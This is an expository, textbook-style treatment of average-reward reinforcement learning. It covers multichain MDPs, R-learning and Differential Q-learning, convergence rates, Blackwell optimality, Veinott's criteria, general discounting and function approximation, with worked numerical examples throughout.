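In a communicating MDP, the highest achievable gain is the same from every state. If it were higher from one state than from another, an agent in the worse state could first travel to the better one. This takes a finite time on average, so it has no effect on the long-run average.

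Yu and Heidt (2026) point out in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that this argument fails wherever a decision can't be reversed. For example, a robot might go down a slope too steep to climb back up, or damage its own parts. They regard essentially any real system with such decisions as a multichain problem.

Suppose we add a staircase to the robot's office. With a high battery, the robot can go down to the basement, and it collects 50 cans on the way. It can't climb back up, and the basement supplies one can per step forever. The highest gain is 1.54 in the office and 1 in the basement, so no single g fits both. Yu and Heidt give the standard remedy, which is a pair of nested equations:

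g(s) = max over all actions a of Σ p(s′|s,a) g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) = max over the actions that attain the first maximum of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) ]

The first equation compares actions only by the gain they lead to. It rules out the stairs, which lead to a gain of 1, because staying leads to 1.54. The 50 cans enter only the second equation, after the stairs have been ruled out. A robot that stays upstairs has less total reward than one that takes the stairs for about 90 steps, and more after that.

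### What the average leaves out

A loss that eventually stops does not affect the average. In the two-choice MDP, an agent that goes left on its first million trips and right on every later trip has a gain of 0.4, the same as one that always goes right. It loses a million units of reward, but its policy is still optimal under this objective. Even a loss that grows without limit does not affect the average if it grows slowly enough. An agent that goes left on trips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and right on all others, also has a gain of 0.4.

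An agent can therefore postpone work indefinitely. Whenever it reaches state 0, the plan "left once more, then right forever" has the highest possible gain. If the agent adopts this plan again each time it returns, it goes left forever and gets an average reward of 0.2. Choosing maximising actions in the Bellman equation prevents this here, because h includes the loss of 1 from each detour. But this protection comes from the solution method, since the detour and the direct route are both optimal under the average-reward objective itself.

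The problem is worst in tasks that end. We can treat a game of chess as an endless task by adding a final state in which the agent receives zero reward forever. Dewanto and Gallagher note that every policy then has a gain of zero, so winning and losing rank equally. Refining the objective with bias, or with discount factors close to 1, can break such ties.

The other weakness concerns mistakes that the agent can't undo. If the robot goes down the stairs on its first step, its average is 1 whatever it does afterwards. A permanent loss should count for a lot. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the robot would take the stairs, because the 50 cans and the basement are together worth 59 and the office is worth only 15.75. But the average gives a permanent loss priority over any one-off gain, so the robot would refuse the stairs even for a billion cans. A learning agent also doesn't know in advance which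 actions are irreversible. It learns what actions do by trying them, and trying the stairs once leaves its average at 1 permanently.

### Learning without a model

The calculations above use the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. Q-learning doesn't need them because it adjusts its estimates after every step. In the average-reward setting, Q(s,a) estimates the total by which rewards will exceed or fall short of the gain if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on.

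Anton Schwartz published the first such method, R-learning, in 1993. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) describes its two updates. The agent adjusts Q after every step, using the reward minus an estimate of the average reward. It adjusts that estimate only after steps on which it took the action it currently rates best. Schwartz did not prove that the estimates converge.

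Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced RVI Q-learning, a learning version of relative value iteration, in 1998 and proved that it converges. The algorithm subtracts a reference function of the Q-values, such as the value of one chosen state–action pair, instead of a separate estimate of the average reward. In *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) object that someone has to choose the reference. A good reference pair is one the agent visits often. In a maze, those pairs are likely to be on the shortest paths to the goal, so choosing well can require already knowing much of the solution.

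Their own method, Differential Q-learning, needs no reference pair. Suppose the agent takes action A in state S, receives the reward R and arrives in state S′. Let R̄ be its running estimate of the highest possible average reward. It then makes three calculations:

1. δ = R − R̄ + max over a of Q(S′,a) − Q(S,A)
2. Q(S,A) increases by αδ
3. R̄ increases by ηαδ

The first line measures how much better the step turned out than the agent expected. The step size α, a small positive number, sets how far each estimate moves, and the positive constant η sets how quickly R̄ moves relative to Q.

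The table shows an example of an agent's first trip to the left in the two-choice MDP. The agent's estimates all start at zero, and α = η = 0.5. L1 to L4 are the other four states on the left-hand loop.

| State | Reward | δ | New Q for that state and action | New R̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| L1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.188 |
| L2 | 0 | −0.188 | −0.094 | 0.141 |
| L3 | 0 | −0.141 | −0.070 | 0.105 |
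| L4 | 0 | 0.395 | 0.197 | 0.204 |

On the last row, δ is positive even though the reward is zero, because the agent is about to return to state 0, which now has a positive estimated value. R̄ is already close to 0.2, the gain of always going left, but this is partly luck. The estimate for going left is now 0.5 and for going right is still 0, so the agent has to explore to discover that right is better. If the estimates converge, R̄ reaches 0.4 and the value of right exceeds that of left by 1.

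The agent can update R̄ even on exploratory steps, because δ compares the outcome with the value of the action the agent took. Once the estimates are correct, δ averages zero for every action, so exploring doesn't lower R̄. R-learning instead compares the outcome with the value of the best action, so a poor exploratory action would wrongly lower R̄. R-learning therefore has to skip exploratory steps when it updates R̄.

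Wan and colleagues prove that both R̄ and the policy's gain converge to the highest gain. They assume the MDP is communicating, the solution for Q is unique up to a constant, and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates. The agent must also keep updating every state–action pair forever, with no pair getting infinitely more updates than another.

The proof starts by noting that each change in R̄ is η times the change in a Q-value, so R̄ always equals η times the sum of all the Q-values, plus a constant fixed by the initial estimates. In the example, the Q-values add up to 0.408, and half of that is 0.204. Substituting this sum for R̄ turns the method into a form of RVI Q-learning with a reference function that the original proof didn't allow, so Wan and colleagues extended the proof to cover it.

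They also compared Differential Q-learning and RVI Q-learning on a queuing task, in which customers worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 wait for ten servers and the agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front. They ran each method 30 times at each setting, for 80,000 steps per run. Both methods typically improved from about 2.2 reward per step, the result of accepting everyone, to about 2.6, with the optimum close to 2.7. Differential Q-learning learned at a similar speed over a wide range of α and η. RVI Q-learning did well with the best reference state–action pair, but poorly with pairs in which all ten servers were free, which rarely happened. These results support the claim that Differential Q-learning is easier to use, but not that it reaches a better policy. The task was also small, with only 88 state–action pairs.

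### Convergence rates and multichain problems

Sample complexity is the number of observed steps that guarantees an error of at most ε, which a proof of eventual convergence doesn't provide. *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a variant of Q-learning needs a number of samples roughly proportional to ε⁻², so halving the error takes about four times as much data. The paper compares this with two 2024 bounds for unichain MDPs, ε⁻⁶ from Bravo and Cominetti and ε⁻⁹ from Jin and colleagues, under which halving the error would take 64 and 512 times as much data, respectively. A 2025 analysis by Chen alone had already reached ε⁻², but only by assuming that the Bellman operator is a contraction.

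Chen and colleagues replace that assumption with the condition that the MDP has a state the agent can reach from every other state under every stationary deterministic policy. State 0 meets this condition in the two-choice MDP, but no state does in the robot's MDP, because of the policy that always waits. They also suppose that the agent stays where it is with probability one half at each step. This "lazy" version has the same gains and the same optimal policies, but it is never periodic. Its Bellman operator is a contraction in a specially constructed measure of distance.

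The ε⁻² rate leaves out constants that depend on the MDP and could be large. The contraction factor in the proof is (1 − 1/(K2^K))^(1/(K+1)), where K is the longest expected time to reach the special state. For the two-choice MDP, K is 5 and the factor is about 0.999. With K = 20, the factor is only about two billionths below 1.

Many such results assume a simulator that can restart from any state, but a robot in an office has only one continuous run of experience. In *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026) prove what they describe as the first finite-sample guarantees for learning from a single run in weakly communicating MDPs. Their value-based method needs about ε⁻² samples and their policy-based method about ε⁻⁴. The agent must gather data with a policy that gives every action a positive probability.

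The value-based method first runs long enough to leave the transient states and list the recurrent ones. It then mixes each new estimate with the original guess, so it doesn't need a contraction. On round k the guess has weight 2/(k + 2), which is 20% on round 8 and 2% on round 98. With exact calculations, the gap between the resulting policy's gain and the optimum is at most 4/(k + 1) times a measure of the initial guess's error. Lee and colleagues give a version for communicating MDPs that needs no advance knowledge of the problem's constants.

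Evaluating one fixed policy is easier, but the estimates can still settle on different solutions in different runs, because h is unique only up to a constant. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that h averages zero over the stationary distribution, which leaves one solution. Its main algorithm uses two independent runs of experience, because this requirement involves a product of two averages, and estimating both from the same data would distort it. The paper proves convergence for policies that are not periodic and that visit every state again and again. Always going left in the two-choice MDP meets neither condition.

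None of these guarantees covers the office with the staircase, which is not even weakly communicating. Lee and Ryu cover it with a method that makes small changes to a policy's action probabilities. They prove that the method gets within ε of the best policy among those that give every action a positive probability. A robot that has any chance of taking the stairs at each opportunity will eventually take them, so every such policy has a gain of 1. The optimum of 1.54 requires giving the stairs a probability of zero. Lee and Ryu acknowledge that the gain can jump at the edge of the set of policies, and that their method searches only the interior.

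Yu and Heidt's algorithms can find the true optimum. They first divide the states into transient states and regions in which the agent can always get back to any state it has left. In the example, the office and the basement are separate regions. RVI Q-learning estimates the highest gain within each region, and ordinary Q-learning then determines whether the agent should stay in a region or leave it. Yu and Heidt prove that their basic algorithm converges to the highest gain from every state and produces an optimal policy after a finite time. That policy may collect little reward before it settles into its long-run behaviour, but two extended versions improve on this.

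The algorithms must be given in advance the states each action can lead to, but not the probabilities. They may also need several runs of experience, because a run that enters the basement provides no further data about the office. Yu and Heidt suggest that an agent could in principle learn the possible transitions by exploring. To learn where a one-way staircase leads, the agent would have to go down it at least once.

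## How the discounted and average objectives are related

A policy's discounted value combines its gain and its bias, and γ sets how much the gain counts. To see this, subtract the gain g from every reward and add it back separately. The amounts added back are worth g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1 − γ), so

v(s) = g/(1 − γ) + E[(R₁ − g) + γ(R₂ − g) + γ²(R₃ − g) + …]

The expectation is the sum that defines the bias h(s), except that its later terms shrink. As γ approaches 1 the shrinking disappears and the expectation approaches h(s). This works even for periodic policies, whose bias is an average of running sums. Therefore

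v(s) = g/(1 − γ) + h(s) + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this expansion to a 1962 paper by the statistician David Blackwell. The table shows a check of the expansion on the two-choice MDP, starting in state 0.

| γ | Policy | g/(1 − γ) | Bias | Predicted value | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Always left | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.487 |
| 0.8 | Always right | 2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.218 |
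| 0.9 | Always left | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.442 |
| 0.9 | Always right | 4 | −0.8 | 3.2 | 3.204 |
| 0.99 | Always left | 20 | 0.4 | 20.4 | 20.404 |
| 0.99 | Always right | 40 | −0.8 | 39.2 | 39.200 |

The gain is multiplied by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the bias is added once. Going right has a gain 0.2 higher and a bias 1.2 lower, so it should have the higher discounted value once the effective horizon exceeds 1.2/0.2 = 6 steps, or γ exceeds 0.833. This is close to the exact switching point of 0.841. In the office with the staircase, taking the stairs has a gain of 1 and a bias of 49, while staying upstairs has a gain of 1.54 and a bias of 0.36. By the same calculation, the robot stays upstairs if its effective horizon is longer than about 90 steps, or γ is above about 0.989.

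Multiplying the expansion by 1 − γ leaves g plus terms that go to zero, so the policy with the higher gain always has the higher discounted value once γ is high enough. When γ is too low, a discounted agent may choose a policy with lower gain, but the expansion limits the loss in average reward to roughly 1 − γ times the difference in bias. If the loss were larger, the policy with the higher gain would also have had the higher discounted value, and the agent would have chosen it.

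### Averaging over the states a policy visits

An exact relation also holds for every γ. The average of a policy's discounted state values, weighted by the policy's own stationary distribution d(s) (its long-run share of time in each state), is g/(1 − γ), with no bias or remainder term.

The proof starts from the policy's Bellman equation, v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s) v(s′). Averaging both sides over d(s) gives

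Σ d(s) v(s) = Σ d(s) r(s) + γ Σ d(s) p(s′|s) v(s′)

The first term on the right is the gain. In the second term, the sum of d(s) p(s′|s) over s is d(s′), because the stationary distribution stays the same from one step to the next. So the second term is γ times the average on the left. If we call that average A, then A = g + γA, so A = g/(1 − γ).

Here are the values on each loop of the two-choice MDP at γ = 0.8, where the agent spends a fifth of its time in each state.

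| Policy | State 0 | 2nd state | 3rd state | 4th state | 5th state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.487 | 0.609 | 0.761 | 0.952 | 1.190 | 1 |
| Always right | 1.218 | 1.523 | 1.904 | 2.380 | 2.975 | 2 |

The averages are 0.2/0.2 = 1 for left and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for right, as the identity requires. Yet an ordinary discounted algorithm with γ = 0.8 goes left, because it compares actions in the agent's current state, and in state 0 left is worth 1.487 and right only 1.218. The average for right is higher because it includes states near the end of the right-hand loop, where the reward of 2 is about to arrive. In state 0 that reward is further away, so it is discounted more. The identity averages each policy's values over the states that policy visits, whereas the algorithm keeps the state fixed and changes the action.

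The same gap appears in methods that adjust a policy's parameters step by step. Dewanto and Gallagher write the gradient of the gain (the direction in which a small parameter change raises it fastest) as the sum of two terms. The first contains the discounted values of actions, which an agent can estimate. The second describes how the stationary distribution shifts when the policy changes. Practical methods usually omit the second term because it is hard to estimate, so they only approximate the gradient of the gain, and the approximation is close only if γ is near 1.

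*Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Solms, 2021) distinguishes state-based from system-based comparisons of policies, and suggests that whoever runs a system usually cares about the system-based score. The difference matters most for an agent that can't represent every policy, because the policies it can represent may not include one that is best from every state.

### Blackwell optimality

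Raising γ eventually makes gain decisive, so we can look for a policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it is optimal for every discount factor γ between that threshold and 1. Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, summarise the standard proof.

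1. For a fixed stationary policy, the discounted values solve a finite set of linear equations. The solution for each state is therefore one polynomial in γ divided by another.
2. The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials. Unless it is zero everywhere, it equals zero at only finitely many values of γ.
3. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies and finitely many states, so there are finitely many such crossings in total. Above the last one, the ranking of policies never changes.

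In the two-choice MDP, the only crossing is at γ = 0.841, so "always right" is Blackwell-optimal. For the can-collecting robot, the best policy on a low battery changes from waiting to recharging at γ = 0.588 and does not change again as γ increases, so "search when high, recharge when low" is Blackwell-optimal.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest gain, since otherwise the g/(1 − γ) term would give it a lower discounted value than a higher-gain policy for γ near 1. However, a policy with the highest gain need not be Blackwell optimal. Going left on the first million trips and right ever after has the highest gain, but as γ approaches 1, its discounted value falls short of the best by an amount approaching a million. Blackwell optimality therefore rules out finite losses that don't affect the average. It treats permanent losses as the average does, because for γ close enough to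 1, even a small difference in gain outweighs any fixed sum.

### Veinott's ladder of criteria

In 1969 Arthur Veinott defined a sequence of criteria linking gain optimality to Blackwell optimality. For n = −1, 0, 1 and so on, a policy is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy and every starting state, the difference between its discounted value and the other policy's, divided by (1 − γ)ⁿ, has a limit inferior of at least zero as γ approaches 1.

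A policy is n-discount optimal if its lead in discounted value over every other policy, divided by (1 − γ)ⁿ, is not negative in the limit as γ approaches 1. With n = −1, the lead is multiplied by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain. With n = 0, the lead itself must not be negative in the limit, so policies with equal gain are compared by bias. With n = 1, dividing by 1 − γ magnifies differences that shrink to zero. Each criterion selects from the policies that satisfy the previous one.

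Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state example in which two policies both collect a total reward of 2 before the task ends and have the same gain and bias. The table shows one way this can happen and adds a third route.

| Route | Rewards | Discounted value | Gain | Bias | Next coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2, then 0 forever | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Slow | 1, 1, then 0 forever | 1 + γ | 0 | 2 | −3 |
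| Short | 1, then 0 forever | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

All three routes end, so they have the same gain. The short route has a lower bias than the other two, which rules it out. The direct route has a discounted value 1 − γ higher than the slow route's, but this difference vanishes as γ approaches 1, so the two tie at n = 0. At n = 1 the difference is divided by 1 − γ, which gives 1, so only the direct route is optimal.

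The last column shows the next term in the expansion after the bias. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines each further coefficient as the bias that the policy would have if its reward in each state were the negative of the previous coefficient. On the slow route, the agent passes through states with biases of 2 and 1 before the end, so the next coefficient is −(2 + 1) = −3. The short route has the highest value in that column, but it has already been ruled out.

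Veinott showed that a policy that satisfies the criterion with n equal to the number of states is Blackwell-optimal, so larger values of n add no further requirement. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) proves that a much smaller n is enough in large problems. If the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W, the required n grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of states times 1 + log W.

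Dewanto and Gallagher state that gain alone is selective enough when every policy keeps visiting every state. This can fail when two policies have the same gain. Suppose state B always leads back to state A and gives no reward. In A, the agent can either take a reward of 4 and move to B, or take a reward of 3 and then move to B or stay in A with equal probability. Every policy keeps visiting both states, and always choosing either action gives a gain of 2. But the bias in A is 1 for taking the 4 and 2/3 for taking the 3, and taking the 4 also has the higher discounted value at every γ, so these finer criteria distinguish policies that gain does not.

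### The Blackwell discount factor

Discounted problems are the easiest to solve, so a natural way to find a Blackwell-optimal policy is to solve the discounted problem with a high γ, but it is difficult to know how high γ must be. Older work used the smallest γ from which a given Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that this isn't sufficient, because a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal might tie with the given policy at a higher γ.

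In this example, the agent makes one choice and then follows a fixed path to an end state. Action 1 is worth 1 at every γ, action 2 is worth 6γ − 8γ², and action 3 is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². Action 2 is worth more than action 1 for γ between 1/4 and 1/2. Action 1 is optimal at every γ from 1/2 upwards, so the older definition gives a threshold of 1/2. But at γ = 3/4 action 3 is also worth 1, so an algorithm run at that γ could return action 3. Above 3/4, action 1 is the only optimal choice.

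Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. Here it is 3/4. The two definitions differ only because of exact ties, which can occur at only finitely many values of γ. An algorithm that computes values approximately can still err near such a tie. For instance, at γ = 0.7, action 3 is worth 0.996.

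The ranking of two policies can provably reverse any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. A policy that is optimal at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 therefore may not be optimal at γ = 0.999.

Their upper bound applies to any finite MDP whose probabilities and rewards are all whole numbers divided by a common denominator m. Let S be the number of states and r the largest absolute value of a reward's numerator. The Blackwell discount factor is then less than 1 − η, where

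η = 1 / (2 N^(N/2+2) (L + 1)^N), with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S × r × m^(2S) × 4^S

The proof turns a crossing between two policies into a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients. The number 1 is also a root, and a theorem from number theory gives a minimum distance between distinct roots. This distance depends on the polynomial's degree N and the sum L of the absolute values of its coefficients.

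For the two-choice MDP, S is 9, m is 1 and r is 2, so η is about 10⁻¹³². The bound therefore guarantees a suitable γ only within 10⁻¹³² of 1, although any γ above 0.841 would work. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it can't distinguish a γ that close to 1 from 1 itself. Dewanto and Gallagher add that rounding causes trouble well before γ gets that close, because the gain term is so large that the bias and lower-order terms are lost. In practice, γ has to be high enough to give the right policy but low enough to avoid these rounding errors. The bound is still useful in theory. The number of digits needed to write η grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain a polynomial-time algorithm by solving the discounted problem as a linear program. Their reduction needs no assumption about which states the agent can reach.

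### Why no fixed discount factor is safe

Every finite MDP has a Blackwell discount factor below 1, but no single γ below 1 exceeds the Blackwell discount factor of every MDP. Suppose we stretch both loops of the two-choice MDP to 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1 at the start of the left loop and 2 at the end of the right. Going right then has the higher discounted return only if 2γ⁹⁹⁹ is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.9993. An agent with γ = 0.999 values the delayed 2 at 0.74, so it goes left forever and gets half the available reward. Raising γ to 0.9999 fixes this case, but with loops of 10,000 steps the agent would go left again.

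Small differences in reward can also raise the threshold. In the original five-step loops, if the reward on the right is 1.01 instead of 2, the optimal choice switches from left to right at γ = 0.9975. The threshold approaches 1 as the reward on the right approaches 1, so any general bound has to restrict the rewards, as the common denominator does. With γ below the threshold, the agent goes left and loses only 1% of the average reward in this example, but the loss is large when large rewards take a long time to arrive.

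If the set of tasks is finite and known, a safe γ exists. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each reasoning problem in a finite collection as an MDP that terminates. Any γ above the largest of their Blackwell discount factors works for the whole collection, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a new problem that needs a longer horizon.

Part of the gap between 0.841 and 1 − 10⁻¹³² comes from a loose proof, but some MDPs do need discount factors extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite constructions with random transitions in which the effective horizon must be on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, where n is the number of states. With 90 states, that is about a billion steps. They tighten the upper bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Their results cover two-player games in which each state belongs to one player,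 and MDPs are the one-player case.

The requirement is much weaker when only gain matters and the environment is deterministic. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that an effective horizon of 8Wn³ is then enough. For the two-choice MDP this is 11,664 steps, so γ = 0.99992 is certain to give the highest average reward.

### Learning, uncertain models and risk

An agent that learns from data also can't establish that two policies have exactly the same gain. Boone and Tuynman consider two policies with gains of 2 and 2 + θ, where the first also collects more reward at the start. If θ is positive, the second policy is better on gain, but if θ is zero, they tie on gain and the first is better on bias. No amount of noisy data can prove that θ is zero rather than tiny and positive.

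Their algorithm treats policies as tied when their estimated difference is below a tolerance, and lowers the tolerance as data accumulates. They prove that in communicating MDPs the probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero for every step of Veinott's ladder. But the agent can stop after a finite time with a stated level of confidence only if exactly one policy satisfies the nested Bellman equations for gain and bias. This condition is the same whether the agent is looking for the highest gain or for a policy that meets the stricter criterion of Blackwell optimality.

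A Blackwell-optimal policy may also not exist in a robust MDP, where the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set and each policy's value is its value under the worst probabilities in that set. In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) construct a case in which the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so there is no last crossing and no Blackwell-optimal policy, even among policies that use the whole history. Infinitely many crossings are possible because the set of probabilities has a curved boundary. If the set has finitely many corners and the uncertainty about each action is separate, Grand-Clément and Petrik's argument applies again.

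Risk aversion also changes the result. In *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Pitera and Stettner (2026) replace the expected total X with (1/θ) ln E[e^(θX)], where θ sets the agent's sensitivity to risk. As θ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary expectation. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so after n steps the agent acts as if its θ were θγⁿ. It therefore becomes less sensitive to risk over time, and its optimal policy usually isn't stationary.

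In the paper's example, read as a problem of minimising costs, the first action has no immediate cost but leads to a cost of 8 half the time. The second has an immediate cost of 1 and leads to a further cost of 8 a tenth of the time. The second has the lower average cost, 1.8 against 4, but its worst outcome is 9 rather than 8, so an agent with θ above about 1.6 prefers the first. An agent that starts with θ = 3 takes the first action, then switches to the second after about 60 steps if γ is 0.99, or about 620 if γ is 0.999.

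Therefore, no single policy is optimal for all γ near 1. Pitera and Stettner describe a weaker property that holds when every state can lead to every other in one step. For any step n, if γ is high enough, the rule that the discounted agent uses on step n would maximise the risk-sensitive average if the agent used it forever. In the example with θ = 3, that rule is to take the free action, because the switch happens after step n once γ is close enough to 1.

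### Arbitrary reward streams

Blackwell's theorem also requires finitely many states. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can take a single prize that grows slightly with each step it waits. The best time to take the prize is step 3 if γ is 0.9 and step 31 if γ is 0.999, and it keeps getting later as γ approaches 1. So no policy is optimal for every γ close to 1, and in the limit the agent waits forever and never collects the prize.

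Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, drops states altogether and asks what is true of any stream of bounded rewards. He gives the reward on step i a weight w(i). The weights must be positive, must never increase and must have a finite sum, but they needn't be geometric. The discounted value from step k is then a weighted average of the rewards from that step on:

V(k) = [w(k)R_k + w(k+1)R_(k+1) + …] / [w(k) + w(k+1) + …]

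With geometric weights, V(k) is 1 − γ times the ordinary discounted value from step k. Blackwell keeps the starting point fixed and moves γ towards 1, whereas Hutter keeps the weights fixed and moves the starting step k later and later. Hutter proves that if V(k) converges as k grows, and the running average of reward from step 1 also converges, the two limits are equal.

Both conditions are needed. If the agent always goes left in the two-choice MDP, the running average converges to 0.2. With γ = 0.9, V(k) goes through 0.244, 0.160, 0.178, 0.198 and 0.220 on every trip and never converges. (The five values average 0.2, by the stationary-distribution identity.)

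Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how fast the agent's horizon grows with age. Hutter measures the horizon at step k as the sum of all remaining weights divided by the current weight. For geometric weights, this is 1/(1 − γ).

| Weight on step k | Horizon at step k | If the average converges, must V(k)? | If V(k) converges, must the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γᵏ | 1/(1 − γ) | No | Yes |
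| 1/(k(k + 1)) | k + 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/(k (ln k)²) | about k ln k | Yes | No |

A running average can converge only if any long run of good or bad rewards is short compared with the agent's age when it occurs. A horizon that grows at least in proportion to age therefore covers many such runs, so V(k) converges too. A fixed horizon may be shorter than a single run. For example, suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 in alternating runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The running average converges to 1/2, but for any fixed γ the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon. V(k) then doesn't converge, because it is close to 1 at the start of each long run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of each long run of 0s.

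Conversely, V(k) can converge when the average does not, but only if the horizon grows faster than the agent's age. For example, in the stream of 1s and 0s whose runs double in length, the running average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 and has no limit. With the weights in the last row of the table, V(k) covers more and more runs as the agent ages, and converges to 1/2.

Hutter proves that the growth conditions can't be weakened for weights that never increase. He also shows why the weights must not increase. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the weights are zero on every step with reward 1, V(k) is always 0 although the average reward is 1/2.

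He recommends weights of 1/k², partly because they don't require choosing a time scale in advance. In the two-choice MDP with 1,000-step loops, an agent with these weights goes left on its first three trips and right on every later one, so it achieves the highest possible gain. Longer loops only delay the switch, whereas for any fixed γ, a long enough loop keeps the agent going left forever.

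## Which objective works when the agent cannot represent every policy

The proof that one policy is best from every state assumes that the agent can choose its action in each state separately. A table with a row for every state makes this possible, but most tasks have too many states for a table. In *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to decide when 8 sensors should send fresh data to a network with 24 users. Each state is a list of 200 numbers between 1 and 160 that record how old the data are, so there are more than 10⁴⁴⁰ states.

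Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, usually a neural network, that calculates the agent's action probabilities from a description of the state. Changing one of the formula's adjustable numbers, called parameters, changes the agent's behaviour in many states at once, so the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. But a network with far fewer parameters than there are states can represent only some policies, and usually not the best one. Xu and colleagues add that standard guarantees can fail, because a change that improves the policy in one state may make it worse in another.

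### The partial-order argument

Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is incompatible with function approximation in endless tasks. Their argument goes as follows.

1. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state.
2. This gives only a partial order. If one policy is better in some states and another is better in others, the definition doesn't rank them.
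3. With a table this is harmless, because some policy is best in every state.
4. With function approximation, the agent usually can't represent that policy, so it should look for the best one it can represent.
5. Usually, no representable policy is at least as good as all the others in every state. "The best representable policy" then has no meaning.

For example, suppose a robot alternates between room A and room B, spending one step in each. Searching the floor finds 3 cans in room A and none in room B. Searching the tables finds none in room A and 4 in room B. The robot's network has one parameter, the probability of searching the floor, which is the same in both rooms. With γ = 0.5, the two deterministic policies compare as follows.

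| Policy | Cans, starting in A | Cans, starting in B | Value from A | Value from B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 3, 0, 3, 0, … | 0, 3, 0, 3, … | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Tables | 0, 4, 0, 4, … | 4, 0, 4, 0, … | 2.67 | 5.33 | 2 |

Searching the floor is better from A, and searching the tables is better from B. If the robot chooses between them at random, a higher probability of searching the floor always raises the value from A and lowers the value from B, so the definition can't rank any two of the robot's policies. A robot that could choose separately in each room would search the floor in A and the tables in B, giving values of 6.67 from A and 7.33 from B.

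The problem doesn't arise if γ is above 0.75. Then 4 cans on the next step are worth more than 3 now, so searching the tables is better from both rooms. But someone who doesn't already know the environment can't tell whether a given γ is high enough.

The argument has had some influence outside reinforcement learning theory. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) gives it as a reason for using average reward instead of discounting.

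### Weighting the states

We can give each state a weight μ(s) and maximise the weighted average of the policy's values, Σ μ(s) v(s). Each policy then has a single number, so we can rank any two of them, but choosing the weights is difficult.

One option is to weight each state by the probability that the agent starts there. A robot that always starts in room A should then search the floor, because the value of doing so is 4 rather than 2.67, even though it will find 1.5 cans per step forever instead of 2. Naik and colleagues object that these weights give too much importance to the early part of the agent's life. An agent that never stops may never see its starting state again.

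Discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters step by step, do have an optimisation problem to solve. Dewanto and Gallagher write the objective as the expected discounted value over the starting states, and this objective is common in practice. The main objection is that it may be the wrong one for an endless task.

Weighting by starting states is natural when runs end and new ones begin. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly treats each response as a run and gives it one score when it is complete. The starting states are the prompts, and the objective is the expected score over them. Since every response ends, this works with γ = 1. With γ = 0.99 per token (a word or part of a word), the score for a 1,000-token response would be multiplied by about 0.00004, which would give the model a strong incentive to be brief.

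Another option is to weight each state by the share of time that the policy itself spends there. The robot spends half its time in each room, so searching the floor scores (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and searching the tables scores (2.67 + 5.33)/2 = 4. By the stationary-distribution identity, these scores are the average rewards of 1.5 and 2 multiplied by the effective horizon, which is 2. Changing γ scales every policy's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Naik and colleagues point out that the ranking is also the same for any other discount weights that depend only on delay and have a finite sum.

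The designer could also fix the weights by hand. In the example, the robot should search the floor if room A has more than 5/7 of the weight, and the tables if it has less. Naik and colleagues accept that this could be useful in some applications. But the designer must then supply the weights as well as the rewards, and needs a reason for choosing them. The weights stop mattering as γ approaches 1, but the objective then approaches average reward, and the designer again faces the problem of not knowing the Blackwell discount factor.

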